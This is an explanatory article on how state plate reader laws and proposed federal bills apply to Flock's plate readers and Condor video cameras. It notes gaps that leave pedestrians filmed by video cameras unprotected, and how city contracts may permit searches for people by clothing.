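States can set stricter limits than the Constitution does. Virginia's plate reader law, in force since July 2025, covers high-speed cameras whose software turns images of plates or vehicles into computer-readable data. The law applies to everything such a system collects, including incidental images. Police generally must delete the data after 21 days. They can use the system to investigate a crime they reasonably suspect took place, to look for missing or endangered people, to investigate human trafficking, and to receive certain alerts.

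If a plate reader in Virginia photographs a van while a woman in a green coat is walking behind it, the law covers her image as well as the van's. Officers would still need one of the permitted reasons to search plate reader pictures for green coats, if Flock ever allowed such searches. These searches are at least technically plausible because the readers' software already detects people. Soyfer and Frommer say Flock at first denied that it does.

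But if a Condor films the same woman on the same corner, Virginia's plate reader law doesn't apply unless the camera is also part of a system that reads plates or vehicles. If it isn't, neither the 21-day limit nor the list of permitted uses protects her. The law therefore gives more protection to a pedestrian whom a plate reader captures by accident than to one filmed by a camera installed to watch people.

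Norfolk shows how this could work. Its police plan to have 65 video cameras of their own in roughly the same areas as the plate readers, to complement them. By April 2026, 34 were active. The video cameras may not be Flock's, but the gap in the law doesn't depend on who made them.

Maine's law also has a 21-day storage limit and defines a plate reader even more narrowly, as a system that converts images of registration plates into data. New Hampshire police have to delete plate records within three minutes, with exceptions for matches, according to the ACLU of Rhode Island (2026). That leaves almost no data for building a record of a car's movements, but it doesn't stop a town from keeping a month of video from a park.

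None of the three plate reader laws has rules for searching separate video by clothing. Other laws in Virginia and Maine restrict police use of facial recognition, but a search for a green coat doesn't use facial recognition. Rhode Island has no plate reader law.

Even the existing limits depend heavily on police following them. Norfolk's police department doesn't think the 21-day limit applies to data officers download. Before Virginia's law took effect, one Norfolk officer repeatedly entered "protestor identification" as the reason for a search, and another typed "la la la la." Officers now have to enter a case or call number, an offense and a short explanation, but the department admits nobody checks whether the numbers are real.

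### The No FLOCK Act and its rivals

Two members of Congress announced the No FLOCK Act on September 16, 2026. The act would tie federal highway money to state limits on Flock cameras and other plate readers, according to *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026). This would pressure states to restrict the cameras without a federal ban.

As announced, the bill probably wouldn't cover pedestrians, except when they appear in plate reader pictures. In everyday speech, "Flock cameras" could include the Condor, but the announcement is about plate readers, and a legal definition based on reading plates would exclude ordinary video. If states responded by copying Virginia's law, police could still search video for a pedestrian without meeting any of that law's conditions.

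The bill's prospects are uncertain. In May a House committee rejected an amendment that would have blocked federal funding for states and cities that use plate readers, according to Demand Progress' *Rick Larsen Helps Sink Bipartisan Ban on Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026). By November 10, lawmakers were backing at least nine bills on plate readers, according to The Atlanta Focal's *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026).

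Some of the other bills would do more for pedestrians. Representative Tim Burchett's Protection Against Mass Surveillance Act would bar federal agencies from using automated systems that "identify, track, or record individuals," The Washington Times (2026) reports. Flock's Condor cameras record individuals, so the ban would cover them even if Flock said it doesn't identify those people. Local police could still buy Condors with local money.

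The Flock-Off Act would cut off federal funding for plate readers and "biometric surveillance cameras," according to Police1's *Bipartisan ‘Flock-Off Act’ would block federal funding for ALPR systems*. Whether a Condor counts as biometric could be disputed, because Flock says its people searches don't use biometric templates. The PRIVACY Act, which avoids that problem, would require federal agents to get a warrant before searching data from state and local surveillance systems, including plate readers and other technologies, according to the Office of Rep. Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces the PRIVACY Act* (2026). The warrant requirement should cover a search for a person by clothing, but only when federal agents make it.

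### What a city approves when it approves plate readers

A city council that votes for license plate readers hasn't in any ordinary sense approved searches for people, though it may not have prohibited them either. By January 2023, Norfolk's police had signed a five-year agreement for 172 plate readers and related software. Flock launched FreeForm two years later, so nobody in Norfolk could have considered it when the police signed.

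The text of the agreement still leaves room for officers to use Flock to look for a person, such as a robber in a cowboy hat. Its stated purpose is "the awareness, prevention, and prosecution of crime," along with police investigations and keeping evidence, and it doesn't limit that purpose to vehicles. The department's first written order on Flock, which came months after officers had started using the system, would also allow such a search, since it permitted use "for law enforcement purposes only."

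A department with only plate readers can't search for people, mainly because Flock's own rules exclude plate reader images from these searches. The department could get around that by connecting video cameras it already has or getting access to someone else's. It might not need another council vote for either, unless local rules require one.

Newer Flock contracts also give cities less control over how they access their data. The ACLU of Rhode Island quotes terms that let Flock alone decide how, when and in what form customers get access. This clause is probably about data delivery, and it doesn't authorize any particular kind of search. But a city that signed it would have a weak case for insisting that the search tool stay as it was when the city approved the contract.

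A council that relied on Flock's old promise never to record pedestrians, which is still on Bloomington's police website, may even have had reason to think it was ruling out surveillance of them. State law doesn't necessarily require officials to correct that impression. California requires public agencies to take public comment at a meeting before they start a plate reader program, but it defines these programs as ones that read plates. Adding people searches on separate video cameras wouldn't trigger a second meeting under that law, though a city's own surveillance ordinance might require one. For a council to approve only plate readers, the contract would have to limit searches to vehicles, and the council would have to require a new vote before police connect any video.
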